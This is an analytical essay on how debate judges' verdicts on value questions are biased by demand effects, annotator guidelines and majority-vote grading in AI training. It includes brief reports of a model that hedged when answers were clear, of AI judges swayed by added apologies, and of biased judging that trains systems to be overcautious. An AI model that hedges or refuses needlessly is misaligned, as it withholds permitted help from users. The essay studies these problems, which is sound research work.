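Professional standards offer some protection, but the case of forensic experts shows how little such standards can guarantee. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie points out that the experts' ethical codes require them to handle a case the same way whichever side hires them. A code helps most when someone can show that a professional broke it, which is hard to do for a verdict on a value question.

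Working for the same evaluator repeatedly probably strengthens the effect. The auditors in these experiments usually learned the manager's attitude from a single paragraph, whereas a judge who works for the same laboratory for a year would know its views in detail before every debate. But a long relationship can also make disagreement safer, if judges see that colleagues who disagree keep their jobs. Because the experiments lasted one session, they cannot show which influence would be stronger.

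The number of people a judge answers to could also matter. In an experiment with 136 auditors, Bagley found that answering to several parties made them more anxious than answering to one, but she did not find that it harmed their performance. Anxiety alone may therefore be a poor guide to whether a judge's verdicts have suffered.

Money is the hardest factor to reproduce in an experiment. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that even honest auditors cannot stay objective under their current relationship with clients. This claim goes further than the experimental evidence, in which the shift toward the evaluator's views sometimes disappeared and rarely outweighed all other influences. But none of the experiments put anyone's livelihood at risk, so they may understate the effect on a judge whose next contract depends on the AI laboratory.

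## What judges believe the researchers want

The auditors and performance raters usually learned a superior's opinion from a sentence or two in the case materials. A debate judge may never read such a sentence, because a laboratory that wants independent verdicts has good reason to leave it out. But judges can still form beliefs about what the researchers hope to see, and even mistaken beliefs can affect their verdicts. Psychologists have worried about this problem in their own experiments for more than sixty years.

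### Participants who want the experiment to work

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to its participants. He had noticed how readily people do what an experimenter asks. When a researcher asked acquaintances to do five push-ups, those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?", while those who had agreed to do a favour typically asked "Why?"

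In another trial, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. After five and a half hours they were still working, and the experimenter gave up. Some participants kept going for hours even when a card told them to tear up every sheet they finished. They said afterwards they had thought the task was an endurance test or something similar.

These informal trials had three or four people in each group. Orne argued that participants want the study to succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and behave in a way that supports it. He called this playing the "good subject" and thought people did it largely without realising. In one of his early experiments, the predicted effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

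Orne also suspected that cues are most powerful when they convey an experiment's purpose without being obvious. Participants who are fully aware of what the experimenter expects may lean the other way in an effort to be honest. If he was right, a hint about the laboratory's view could influence a debate judge more than a plain statement of it. Most later researchers measured the effect by stating their expectations outright, so their results may not apply to hints.

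### How a judge could work out the laboratory's view

Orne's list of cues includes rumours about the research, how participants are recruited, the experimenter, the setting and everything communicated during the experiment. A debate project has equivalents of most of these. An advertisement for people to help make AI "safer" suggests that the laboratory would welcome a refusal in the expedition debate, while one for people to help make it "less preachy" suggests the opposite.

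Judges who know which laboratory they are working for can also look up its public positions. Evidence on whether a researcher's identity affects answers is mixed. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) cites a study in which changing the researcher's race and gender in an online consent form had no discernible effect on the results. But *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) cites an experiment in Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much money participants gave away. A name on a screen is probably a weaker cue than a person in the room. Still, a judge can infer more about the preferred verdict from the name of a laboratory with a published policy on dangerous activities than from a researcher's race or gender.

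The wording of a question can suggest what the researchers think. "Should the assistant respect the climber's decision?" and "Should the assistant help somebody risk their life?" describe the same case, but a judge could reasonably guess that their writers held different views.

Practice rounds are harder to make neutral because, without an answer key, a trainer's comment on a verdict usually conveys an opinion. A judge who hears "good work" after giving a 6 and "did you consider the climber's autonomy?" after giving a 3 has learned something about the laboratory's views, even if the trainer only meant to encourage careful reading.

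Follow-up questions can reveal an unstated view. Suppose the laboratory asks judges to explain 30% of their verdicts below 4 and 5% of those above 4. A judge who has recorded 20 of each will have explained about six low scores and one high score. The researchers may just find low scores more surprising, but the judge can see that low scores lead to more questions. Explanations also take time, so a judge might start to avoid low scores without caring what the laboratory thinks.

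Several weak cues can add up to a confident guess. De Quidt and colleagues model a participant who combines signals about the researchers' aim using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In a simplified version of their model,

recorded verdict ≈ own verdict + k × m

where m runs from −1 (certain that the researchers want a lower score) to 1 (certain that they want a higher one), and k is how far the judge would move if certain. Suppose a judge starts with no idea what the laboratory wants, and each cue has a 65% chance of pointing the right way. One cue in favour of helping gives m = 0.3. Three independent cues that agree make the judge about 86% sure, which gives m = 0.73. If k is 1, a judge who privately favours a 3 would record 3.3 after one cue and about 3.7 after three. The judge needs to know only the direction of the laboratory's view, not that it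 is exactly a 6.

Researchers may not notice the cues they give. The psychologist Olivier Klein and his co-authors examined the method sections of experiments in two psychology journals and found that they usually contained little or no information about what might create demand characteristics. Asking participants afterwards whether they guessed an experiment's purpose is also difficult, because of what Orne called a "pact of ignorance". Participants know that admitting they guessed could make their data useless, and experimenters don't want to lose the data, so neither presses the question. A debate judge who hopes for more work has another reason to deny having guessed.

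### Favouring an answer and hoping that debate works

A judge may believe that the researchers favour one answer, or that they hope to find that debate is a good method. These beliefs distort verdicts in different ways.

If judges think the laboratory wants the assistant to help the climber, their scores will rise whatever they thought before the debate, which benefits the same debater every time. This effect should be small on questions where judges have no idea what the laboratory thinks.

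A judge who thinks the researchers want debate to succeed may change their rating to show that the arguments made a difference. Suppose half of the judges favour a 3 before the debate and half favour a 5, and each moves one point towards the other group for this reason. They all record a 4, so the average has not changed, but the laboratory may conclude that debate brings people with opposing views to agreement. In training, such judges would tend to reward whichever debater argued against their initial opinion.

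The same belief could have other effects. Some judges might avoid a 4 because it produces no winner, and others might exaggerate their confidence or how useful they found the arguments. On a factual question the belief could be harmless, since the best way to make debate look good is to try hard to find the right answer. A wish to seem persuadable also doesn't easily explain why debates made judges more accurate in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, because that wish gives judges no reason to move toward the truth.

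Asking for a verdict both before and after the debate makes this problem more likely. Orne remarked that when a test is given twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student" knows that the experimenters expect a change. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston argued in 2021 that survey researchers could largely dismiss such worries and should ask twice whenever possible. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this advice rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

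### What happened when researchers stated their expectations

De Quidt and colleagues measured demand effects by deliberately creating them. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, who each did one of 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, making a risky investment or pressing keys for pay. Some participants read that the researchers expected people with these instructions to do more than they normally would, such as give or invest more, while others read that the researchers expected them to do less. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant in most tasks.

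A more direct request had a much larger effect. When the instructions told participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower amount, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 across the tasks. In the key-pressing task, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that participants valued pleasing the experimenter about as much as a 20% increase in their piece rate.

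In the expedition debate, judges' honest readings were assumed to average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.2. If half of each gap comes from the people pushed upward, a stated expectation would raise that average by about 0.08 points and a request for a favour by 0.36. The share of judges scoring above 4 would rise from about 20% to 22% with the stated expectation and to 30% with the request.

Mummolo and Peterson found even less movement. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. One tested the hypothesis that people would be more willing to let a white supremacist group hold a rally if the account they read emphasised free speech. Telling respondents the hypothesis in advance did not make them more likely to confirm it in any of the five experiments.

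They then offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased the expected effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on the use of military force. In an experiment on welfare, it added 5 points, which was borderline statistically significant. The bonus made no detectable difference among respondents recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

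One reason for caution is that Mummolo and Peterson measured differences between groups. If knowing the hypothesis had made everybody slightly more tolerant of the rally, whichever version of the article they read, the difference between the groups would have stayed the same. In a debate, a shift in everybody's answers could change the winner. Survey respondents also had a harder task, because they had to work out how their own answer would contribute to a comparison with people who had read a different version. A debate judge who wants to please the laboratory only has to pick the side it prefers. De Quidt and colleagues' figures are more relevant here because they measure how far the answers themselves moved.

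More recent experiments have also mostly found small effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,254 participants on Prolific. Telling participants the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their judgments or behaviour. In one experiment, participants judged a moral dilemma, which is the closest of these tasks to a value question, although they did not hear two sides argue about it.

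Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used the "do us a favor" wording with 236 students. The sentence appeared in red on the screen and in the recorded instructions, but it hardly changed the students' decisions about lotteries, savings and donations. Online participants moved only slightly more. Even when the researchers pushed two groups in opposite directions, they could not eliminate or reverse a real difference between them, though in large online samples they could create an apparent difference where none existed. Researchers' expectations might also be too weak to overturn a clear verdict in a debate but strong enough to decide one that divides the judges evenly.

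*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies. On average, explicit cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about a quarter of them move responses away from the hypothesis, which is consistent with Orne's remark about leaning the other way. A laboratory therefore cannot correct its verdicts by subtracting the average effect.

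De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this research in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* and conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. That is reassuring for an economist who wants to know whether an effect exists, but less so for a laboratory that trains a system on thousands of verdicts, because even a small bias in the same direction would remain in the average.

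### Inattention

Demand effects may be small in surveys because many respondents barely read the instructions. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys on Mechanical Turk, explicitly telling respondents the hypothesis raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 10 to 22 percentage points. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses this explanation and attributes it to a researcher named Sood.

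De Quidt and colleagues found some evidence that attentive participants respond more to researchers' stated wishes. In their panel of about 3,000 people representative of the American population, roughly 65% failed an attention test, and those who passed responded significantly more than those who failed. On Mechanical Turk, only 10% failed, and the difference was not significant. Debate judges have to read closely, so they would probably notice more cues about what the researchers want than a typical survey respondent would.

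But inattention cannot explain everything. Participants in Woodley and colleagues' experiments changed their beliefs about the hypothesis, so at least some had read it, yet their judgments stayed the same.

### Why accountable people seem to move further

The gaps in the accountability experiments were generally larger, at about 0.7 standard deviations for the auditors and up to 0.85 for the forensic experts. The tasks were very different, but these gaps are closer to the effect of asking for a favour than to that of stating an expectation.

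De Quidt and colleagues offer a clue to the reason. Their two kinds of wording were about equally good at telling participants which result the researchers wanted, yet the request moved behaviour more than four times as far as the other wording. The request may have made participants more certain of the researchers' aim in a way that the study's simple question about beliefs could not detect. But people may also need a reason to act on what they know. An anonymous respondent answers once and never has to explain the answer, whereas an auditor will have to face the manager and an annotator may need more work from the client.

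The belief also differs in content. A researcher who expects people to give more money to a stranger is making a prediction, which is no reason to think that giving more is right. But a laboratory that thinks an assistant should help the climber has an opinion on the question the judge is answering, and a judge could defer to that opinion without wanting to please anyone.

Accountability is only part of the explanation. In the experiments Wood and Quinn collected, people shifted their stated views on private questionnaires when they merely expected to hear an opposing speech. Those people were preparing for an argument, which survey respondents who read a hypothesis don't need to do.

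The 1989 experiment gives some reason to doubt that demand characteristics produced Tetlock's results. Participants who learned their partner's politics may have guessed that the experimenter expected them to conform. But people who were simply trying to confirm the hypothesis could have done so whether they listed their thoughts before or after giving their opinions, and only those who listed their thoughts first shifted their opinions.

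### Workers who guess what the client wants

Crowdworkers need a high approval rate to qualify for later studies, which gives them a practical reason to learn what researchers want. This does not seem to make them unusually eager to please. When de Quidt and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with the representative panel, whose members had less experience of such studies, the panel was about as sensitive to the researchers' wishes as the workers were (0.03 standard deviations more, not a significant difference). This may be because workers have learned that researchers reject submissions for carelessness, not for opinions. An annotator whose client regularly queries or rejects certain value judgments would learn that opinions matter too. The $0.25 bonus suggests that workers do adjust their answers when they are paid to agree, as the students in Robin and colleagues' experiment did.

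Workers are also only moderately good at guessing a study's hypothesis. Without any hint, 33% of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents picked the right one from a list of six or seven, about twice what chance would produce. Those who guessed right in one experiment were not much more likely to do so in another (correlations between pairs of experiments ranged from −0.02 to 0.36), so guessing does not look like a stable skill that a laboratory could screen for. Annotators who work for one client for months have far more opportunity to learn its preferences, and these one-off surveys don't measure how well they learn them.

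The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues used human debate judges, but neither varied what the judges believed about the researchers. They therefore can't show how much a judge's guess about what the researchers want would affect the verdict. Until somebody runs an experiment that varies this belief, estimates for debate have to come from other tasks.

Judges' wrong guesses about what the laboratory wants can also affect the result. If half of the judges in the expedition debate think the laboratory wants a 6 and the other half think it wants a 2, their shifts will partly cancel when the laboratory averages the verdicts. But if nearly all of them assume that an AI company wants its product to refuse dangerous requests, they will all lower their scores. The laboratory could then train its system to be more cautious than either its staff or the judges think it should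 be.

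## How annotator guidelines shape verdicts on values

A laboratory can write down its view so that judges don't guess wrongly about what it wants. Organisations that pay annotators to label data usually do this in a guideline. A debate judge who works from a guideline does a similar job but also hears arguments. The guideline may contain the answer before the debate begins.

### What a guideline contains

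Suppose the laboratory writes a guideline for cases like the expedition. It might first define an acceptable request as one that is lawful and does not put other people at serious risk. It might then rank the safety of third parties above the user's freedom, and the user's freedom above the user's own safety. It could next give worked examples, such as a mountaineer who asks for help with a solo winter climb and gets a 6. The last part might cover edge cases, such as a user who seems distressed.

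The definition does not specify whether danger to rescuers counts as a serious risk to others. The ranking makes this question more important but does not answer it. The example answers it, because a winter climber may also need rescuing, but includes no argument for that answer.

Some research projects give annotators only a sentence or two of guidelines, while the guidelines that Facebook's moderators used, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even long guidelines leave some judgments to annotators. One set of 11 criteria for hate speech included the use of a "problematic" hashtag, so annotators had to decide which hashtags were problematic.

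### How researchers enforce one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers managed about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, an early assistant. The researchers chose the contractors partly by how well their labels agreed with the researchers' own. The researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

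Selecting people this way can shift verdicts even if nobody conforms. Suppose the laboratory hires only the half of the candidates whose honest readings of the expedition debate are closest to its 6. If candidates' readings average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.2, as assumed earlier, the judges it hires would average about 4, and 40% of them would score above 4, compared with 20% of all candidates.

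In other projects, experts check the labels afterward and either overrule annotators or lead a discussion until the group settles on an answer. These checks require some idea of what counts as a mistake. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), in its interview questions, defines annotation errors as labels that don't match the stated guidelines. By that definition, a judge who has read the mountaineer example and still gives the expedition a 3 has made an error, even if the judge has good reasons for the score.

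Labels are also hard to trace to the rules that produced them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually do not record which guideline they used, and proposes that they should. Without that record, a laboratory that receives a label of 5 cannot tell whether the ranking, the example or the debate led to it.

### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone who collects labels on a subjective question should choose between two approaches. They can ask annotators for their own views, as in a survey (descriptive annotation), or ask them to apply the one view set out in the guideline, whether or not they share it (prescriptive annotation).

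To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 workers in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20. Every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers had chosen posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful and were asked to disregard what other people might think. The second group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech. They were given detailed guidelines and asked to disregard their own feelings. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

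| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hateful to you? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first group's figures imply that people would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, so their observed agreement of 73.9% was only slightly better. With detailed guidelines, chance agreement was about 71% and observed agreement was 93.7%.

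Detailed guidelines can evidently make people with different opinions give nearly the same answers, but the group that received the short definition agreed about as little as the people who gave their own views. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. A laboratory that gives its judges a one-sentence definition may therefore still be collecting opinions, even though the verdicts look like applications of a standard.

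The experiment cannot show which part of the detailed guidelines mattered. High agreement also does not make the labels right, since different criteria might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

Guidelines do not always produce close agreement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of 15 and 20 crowdworkers applied written codebooks to quotations on subjective topics and reached only low to medium agreement, depending on the label. OpenAI's contractors, who had instructions and a chat room, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A guideline for value questions could produce anything from near-unanimity to persistent disagreement, depending on how much it leaves to interpretation.

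### When following the guideline is the job

There are good reasons to hold annotators to one standard. A company that moderates a website needs labels that match its policy, and a written policy lets outsiders see the view behind the labels and object to it. Leaving annotators to their own judgment does not remove bias either. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and others, who found racial bias in hate speech labels and could reduce but not eliminate it with targeted instructions.

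A debate can still be useful when the judge has to apply a guideline. The debaters can argue about whether this expedition would put rescuers at serious risk, and the judge can rule on that question the way a court applies a law its judges might not have voted for. A judge who gives a 6 because the guideline requires it is applying the laboratory's policy, as the laboratory asked, rather than using the acceptability heuristic.

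The laboratory would mislead readers if it later presented the same verdict as the judge's independent view. If it reported that 90% of judges favoured helping after hearing both sides, readers would take this as evidence that the arguments for helping are convincing, when the people who wrote the guideline had already decided the verdict. A company could make the same mistake by training a model on such verdicts and describing it as aligned with human values.

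A laboratory that collects real opinions cannot easily tell whether a judge who departs from the majority disagrees or was careless. Röttger and colleagues add that representing the range of views in a population can take dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. In one project they cite, 641 people labelled just 15 texts. A laboratory with thousands of debates could not afford that many annotators for each one, and might write a guideline simply to make the answers more consistent.

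Even an honest prescriptive guideline can hide a choice between values in its examples. People can find and challenge a sentence that puts an adult's freedom above the safety of rescuers, but they may not notice that an example that gives a mountaineer a 6 implies much the same thing.

### The marks that instructions leave

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied how much the examples in instructions shape what annotators write. They examined 14 sets of questions that researchers use to test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with an average of about eight examples.

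Parmar and colleagues looked for the most common wording in each set of instructions. On average, it appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the items crowdworkers wrote. In some collections, it was more common in the workers' items than in the examples. For one collection, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", compared with about 59% of the questions workers wrote.

Some questions might naturally take that form, so Parmar and colleagues also had 10 graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. Of the questions about how long an event lasts, 68% used the dominant wording when the instructions included examples, compared with 38% when they didn't. For questions about whom or what a text refers to, the shares were 32% and 8%.

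This evidence is old and applies only indirectly to debates. The students were inventing questions, which leaves more room for imitation than choosing a number from 1 to 7, and they copied phrases, not moral judgments. But the task gave them no reason to think the examples were the only acceptable answers. A judge who sees that an employer marked a case 6 has more reason to treat that score as correct.

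The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged their own influence on the labels, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study," and by extension to OpenAI's. They added that the labelers' preferences depended on the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that the work was paid.

They also suspected that one instruction had made the model hedge too much. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one does not know, and the trained model sometimes hedged when the answer was fairly clear. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers did not test whether the instruction caused this, but the explanation is plausible, because labelers who took "humility" to mean hedging would have rewarded hedging even when the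 answer was clear.

### Reversing the examples

A laboratory can test whether its examples decide the verdict by reversing them while keeping the definitions. For the expedition debate, it would randomly split its judges into two groups and give both the same definition and ranking. One group would read that the winter mountaineer got a 6, and the other that the same mountaineer got a 2 because rescuers might have to go out in a storm. Both groups would then judge the same debate.

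If both groups gave similar verdicts, the examples did not determine the judges' answer. If the first group averaged 4.5 and the second 2.7, the examples largely determined it. With 100 judges in each group and a standard deviation of 1.2, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about a third of a point.

A third group given no examples would show which set of examples changed people's scores more. If that group averaged 3, the example scored 6 would have raised scores by 1.5 points, while the example scored 2 would have lowered them by only 0.3. The laboratory's preferred example would then account for most of the gap between the first two groups.

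The test works only if the definitions are compatible with both sets of examples. If the guideline stated outright that danger to rescuers never justifies refusal, the reversed example would contradict it and confuse judges. But the laboratory's answer would then be in the definition, where everyone could see it, and the examples would matter less.

A large gap shows that the verdict depends on the example, but it does not prove that anyone did something wrong. Examples are a normal way to explain vague terms such as "serious risk", and judges who use them this way are doing what the laboratory asked. When the gap is large, the laboratory should either state the principle behind the example openly or stop describing the verdict as a result of the debate.

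Parmar and colleagues suggest weakening the influence of any one example by showing each annotator a different random sample from a varied pool. For value questions, the pool would need examples that favor each side, and a laboratory with a firm view may find those hard to write.

High agreement with the laboratory's own labels cannot replace the test, because people can reach the expected label without using the definition. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 AI judges compare answers to safety-related requests with copies that differed only by an apology added at the start. Most judges rated the apologetic copy as safer, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. When the two answers came from different models, an apology changed a model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Judges that agreed more with human labels were not necessarily harder to fool. They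 may have learned that safe answers often contain apologies, just as a debate judge may learn that mountaineers get a 6.

### How laboratories instruct annotators now

The AI company Cohere uses a written policy, rather than annotators' own judgment, to make the final decision on whether a request to an AI system is unsafe. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) describe how professional annotators marked whether each request touched on one of five topics, such as self-harm or misinformation, and whether its severity was low or high. The policy then determined whether that combination counted as unsafe. Alloula and colleagues say this follows the approach of leading laboratories, and cite documentation from Google and Microsoft.

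This separates describing a case from deciding what to do about it. The company can change its policy without paying anyone to relabel the data, and its value judgment appears in the policy instead of in thousands of individual labels. But the severity rating also involves some of that judgment. For violence and hate, neutral information is rated low severity and content that supports a hateful ideology "explicitly or implicitly" is rated high, so annotators must still decide what counts as implicit support.

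Under a similar scheme for the expedition, the judge would say only how dangerous the trip is and to whom, and the policy would determine whether that answer becomes a 2 or a 6. This might be a sensible way to apply a policy, but it could not replace a debate about what the assistant should do, because it would not reveal the judge's view on that question.

Outsiders often cannot check the guidelines that annotators read. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but released guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned annotator training for 18.7%. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave fewer details than papers that used them to build a dataset.

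These percentages are approximate, because even human readers often disagreed about whether a paper had made its guidelines available. The sample covers research papers, not the private instructions companies give their contractors. Still, if a paper reports that its annotators agreed but omits the guideline, readers cannot tell whether the annotators shared an opinion or followed the same instruction.

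### Published behaviour specifications

A judge who never receives a guideline may still look up the laboratory's values. Some AI companies publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe how they want their models to behave.

A published specification is a clearer cue than a trainer's remark or the wording of a question. It can give reasons as well as conclusions, and a judge can return to it before every debate. If it doesn't mention expeditions, the judge has to infer what the company would want from its general principles, and may get this wrong. A principle about respecting adults' choices suggests a 6, while one about avoiding harm to third parties suggests a lower number.

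Hiding the laboratory's name may help less than expected. Alloula and colleagues note that leading companies' safety policies share many elements, and that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a standard list of 13 hazard categories for safety tests. A judge who knows one company's policy can therefore make a reasonable guess about another's. Such guesses work better for familiar hazards than for questions on which the companies differ.

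Debaters can also spread the laboratory's view. If the laboratory trained them to follow its specification, they may repeat its principles and phrases without being asked. A judge who has never read the specification could then pick up the laboratory's view from their arguments.

None of this is a good reason to keep specifications secret, because people can only challenge a view if they can see it, as Röttger and colleagues argue about guidelines. But a laboratory that publishes its values cannot assume that its judges do not know them. It could ask judges after the debates whether they had read the specification, although those who had might also differ from the others in their interest in AI or their politics.

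### AI judges that keep to their own definitions

AI judges seem not to follow guidelines readily enough, unlike people who follow them too readily. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 language models a safety policy and asked them to classify requests as safe or unsafe. People had already marked each request's topic and severity, so the researchers could change the policy and work out the new correct answers.

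The models were about as accurate with the original policy as with no policy. The researchers then tried two altered versions. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even in neutral information. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the models changed about 5% of their answers on average, though the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

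The models were not simply bad at following instructions. When an absurd policy made any mention of a ball sport unsafe, most of them classified more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other subjects correctly. When the researchers removed the idea of safety from the altered safety policies and asked the models to sort requests into categories "1" and "2", the models followed the policies more closely and changed more than twice as many answers. Alloula and colleagues conclude that safety training gives models a firm idea of what is unsafe, which a definition in the prompt does not easily override.

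However, changing more answers did not always improve accuracy. With the stricter policy and the models' replies included, average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when the labels were neutral. Guessing would score about 50%, because this measure weights safe and unsafe cases equally. Neutral labels improved accuracy in most of the other comparisons with altered policies.

The evidence does not support a simple contrast in which people follow definitions and models do not. The workers given only a short definition of hate speech also labelled posts much as people giving their own opinions did, and the policy for the AI judges contained only a few lines on each topic. Neither study gave people and models the same altered definition. The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may follow unfamiliar policies more closely.

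An AI judge that does not follow a laboratory's definition is still not independent, because its standard for what is acceptable comes largely from the company that trained it. In the expedition debate, a laboratory that used its own model as the judge might get a verdict that matched its own view without writing a guideline. If it used another company's model, the verdict might match that company's view, even if the guideline called for a different answer.

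## Judging the judge by the majority verdict

A laboratory that checks each verdict against what most other judges decided gives its judges the majority's view to conform to, even if it keeps its own opinions private and publishes no guideline. Judges then have a reason to predict how others will vote, which is a different task from deciding who won the debate.

### How a majority becomes the answer key

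When a question has no answer key, researchers often make one from several people's labels. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked three experts whether AI systems that write software had met 365 requirements. The experts first worked separately, and pairs of them disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the requirements. They then argued until they reached a consensus, which the researchers used as the standard, counting each expert's earlier departures from it as errors. For one of the systems, the least accurate expert had an error rate of about 24%, compared with 6% for the majority vote of the three experts' original labels.

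The comparison favors the majority because the same three people produced both the votes and the consensus. When two of them agreed at first, the third could change the result only by persuading both. Zhuge and colleagues also acknowledge that some disagreements came from resolving an ambiguity differently and were not necessarily mistakes. The researchers also scored AI judges by how often they matched the consensus.

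The voters can also be machines. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted AI systems' answers into six types, such as refusing, asking for clarification and offering a safe alternative. A small language model labelled each answer three times under differently worded instructions. Two matching votes could settle the label if the dissenting vote had low confidence, and a panel of AI judges handled the remaining disagreements. One human rater checked 105 answers and agreed with 72 of the final labels (69%). Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that the small model's three votes may share systematic errors.

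Majority verdicts are still useful because they cancel independent mistakes, such as misreading a debate or clicking the wrong button. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Adding voters also doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share. Value questions have no agreed right answer for a majority to approach, though the laboratory can still learn from the vote which answer most judges prefer.

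The majority becomes an evaluator when the laboratory grades annotators by how often they agree with it. For example, the laboratory can hide test items that already have labels among the ordinary work, then drop annotators who miss too many. This is a sensible check for carelessness on factual items, but if the labels are majority opinions on value questions, it removes people for disagreeing.

Suppose a laboratory hides 10 test debates on value questions in each batch and dismisses any judge who disagrees with the majority on three or more. A careful judge who disagrees with the majority on 30% of value questions has a 62% chance of being dismissed after one batch, compared with 7% for a judge who disagrees on 10%. Judges don't know which debates are tests, so they have a reason to follow the majority in every debate.

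Dismissing judges who disagree with the majority can create agreement even if nobody conforms. Among 100 judges who vote honestly on debates like the one about the expedition, 70 might favour helping (A) and 30 might favour refusing (B). Each judge who favours A would agree with about 70% of the other judges, and each who favours B with about 29%. A rule that removes everyone below 50% agreement would remove all 30 dissenters. The next batch of verdicts would then be unanimous, and the laboratory might think that its judges had improved.

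### The price of a dissenting vote

Paying for agreement gives judges a more immediate reason to conform. Suppose a laboratory pays a judge $1 if their verdict matches that of another judge chosen at random. A judge who thinks B won the debate, but expects 70% of the others to vote A, can expect to earn $0.70 on average by voting A and $0.30 by voting B. Voting honestly therefore costs that judge an average of $0.40.

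More generally, if the payment is C and the judge expects a share q of the others to vote A, the cost of voting B is

Cq − C(1 − q) = C(2q − 1)

This formula depends only on q, not on the judge's own opinion of the debate, so a judge who wants to earn more should study the other judges. If 70 judges privately favour A, 30 favour B and all of them know this, each of the 30 can earn more by voting for A. If they all do, the record will show 100 votes for A, and nobody will be able to recover the 30 dissenting opinions from it.

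Most people would probably give up some money to be honest, but the minority can still disappear gradually. Suppose 10 of the 30 dissenters would give up to $0.30 to vote honestly, another 10 would give up to $0.50, and the last 10 would give up to $0.70. At first, an honest vote for B costs $0.40, so only the first 10 switch to A. Once the judges learn that 80% now vote A, the cost rises to $0.60 and the next 10 switch. At 90% it rises to $0.80 and the last 10 switch too, although 20 of the 30 would have stayed honest if the cost had remained at $0.40.

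A false belief about the majority can have the same effect. If 60 judges privately favour B but everyone thinks most of the others favour A, the judges who care only about the money will all vote A. The unanimous result will then seem to confirm their belief. An AI company's judges could easily make this mistake if they all assume the others know and follow the company's policy.

Ratings on a scale are less fragile if judges put some weight on honesty. Suppose each judge compromises between their own reading and the average they expect from the others, giving their own reading twice the weight. This is the same weighting as in the earlier model of a single verdict, where the judge compromised with the laboratory's view. If the judges' honest readings average 3 but they all expect an average of 6, they will record an average of 4 in the first debate, then 3.3 and 3.1 in similar debates as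 they learn what the others actually reported. The average returns to 3, but individual ratings stay closer together than they should. A judge whose honest reading is 1 would end up recording about 1.7.

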